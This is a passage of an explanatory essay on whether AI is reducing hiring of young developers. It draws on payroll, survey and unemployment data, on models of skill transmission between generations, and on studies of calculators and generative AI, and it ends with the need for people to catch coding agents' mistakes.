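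Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused. The payroll researchers describe their findings as a correlation, and the results of their own checks were mixed. The estimate for the youngest workers barely changes when the researchers control for each occupation's exposure to rising interest rates, or when they leave out computer occupations. But when they compare jobs with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the fifths most and least exposed to AI halves, from 18 to 9 percentage points. That could mean something else went wrong for young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It could also mean AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case the control removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

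The timing is also disputed. Jobs exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground to other jobs before ChatGPT. By November 2022 they were roughly back to where they had been before the boom, but they then fell well below that, which a return to normal would not explain. However, according to the dashboard, when the researchers control for the most factors, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the earlier losses were mostly due to other causes. This is plausible for programmers, because the first version of ChatGPT could do far less of a junior's job than current agents can.

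Other data show a smaller change. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs for the youngest workers was 13 percentage points in the payroll records but only 2 in a large government survey, where it could be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, the two figures were much closer, at 23 and 21 points. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses another national survey and finds that young workers have lost ground relative to older workers in exposed jobs, although the number of young people in these jobs has barely changed.

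Unemployment figures also show little sign of a general effect. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, calculates that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the most exposed occupations and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed. These figures combine all ages, so they could hide a problem for people in their early twenties. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) finds that employment of programmers has kept growing, but far more slowly since ChatGPT appeared. A slowdown in the industries that employ programmers does not explain this.

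Good evidence shows that young developers are having a harder time getting hired, and AI is probably part of the cause. That evidence doesn't show that firms are cutting back because rivals might poach the people they train. A firm that uses an AI agent for junior work would hire fewer juniors even if they could never leave.

### What later generations learn

Cutting junior jobs could leave fewer experts later. Enrique Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models an economy where beginners learn by working with experts on entry-level tasks. In the model, when AI takes over those tasks, output rises at once, but the next generation learns less, which can slow growth in the long run. An AI assistant that gives beginners expert advice can make up for some of the loss, but it can also weaken their incentive to learn through practice.

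The conclusion depends on how much expertise people gain from entry-level work. The outages in the study of support agents suggest that people can gain some expertise from the tool. Programmers may also be able to learn in other ways, such as by reviewing code written by an AI agent, though nobody has tested whether this produces experts.

Krakauer extends his model of competence and tool use to a whole population and finds two stable outcomes, one where nearly everyone keeps the skill and one where nearly everyone relies on the tool. A society can remain dependent even if it would be better off with widespread competence, because one person who relearns the skill bears the whole burden and changes little for everyone else. Firms face a similar problem when they would all benefit from more trained juniors but don't want to pay for them. Krakauer did not fit this part of the model to data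 on any profession.

### Skills that people are right to drop

Keeping a skill takes time that people could spend learning something more useful. Few programmers could write the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs. This rarely causes trouble, because compilers seldom make mistakes and a few specialists can fix the ones they make. Similarly, a programmer who has forgotten the name of a function has lost very little, since she can look it up in seconds.

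Pocket calculators are the best-studied example. The two meta-analyses that Margondai and colleagues cite, by Hembree and Dessart in 1986 and by Ellington in 2003, found an overall benefit. The improvement was clearest when pupils could also use calculators in the test, which is weak evidence about what they could do alone. When pupils were tested without calculators, Ellington's results were mixed but showed no harm. The one exception Hembree and Dessart reported was that average fourth-grade pupils, aged about nine or ten, had weaker basic skills after sustained calculator use.

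Margondai and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used everyday technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is evidence against the idea that relying on devices generally damages the mind. It does not show that technology protects people, because those whose minds are still sharp may find it easier to use.

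The usual reply is that generative AI takes over reasoning as well as calculation. Margondai and colleagues cite only limited evidence that this makes a difference. One study measured the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those using a language model had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and 83 per cent of them could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Other researchers have since published a critique of the study's analysis and reporting. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers, people with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, but they may have checked less because the task was easy.

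The randomised experiments with Turkish pupils and with programmers learning Trio support the reply better, at least for people who are still learning. But the guided tutor did not harm the pupils in this way, so the effect depends on whether the tool leaves the reasoning to the learner. None of these results shows that generative AI makes experts lose the ability to reason.

Coding agents are also less reliable than calculators. A working calculator doesn't make arithmetic errors, so few people need to be able to check it by hand. Agents still make mistakes that look like good work, and someone has to recognise them. As agents improve, those mistakes will become rarer and more programming skills will be safe to drop. But the paradox of supervision described at Anthropic would still apply to the remaining mistakes.
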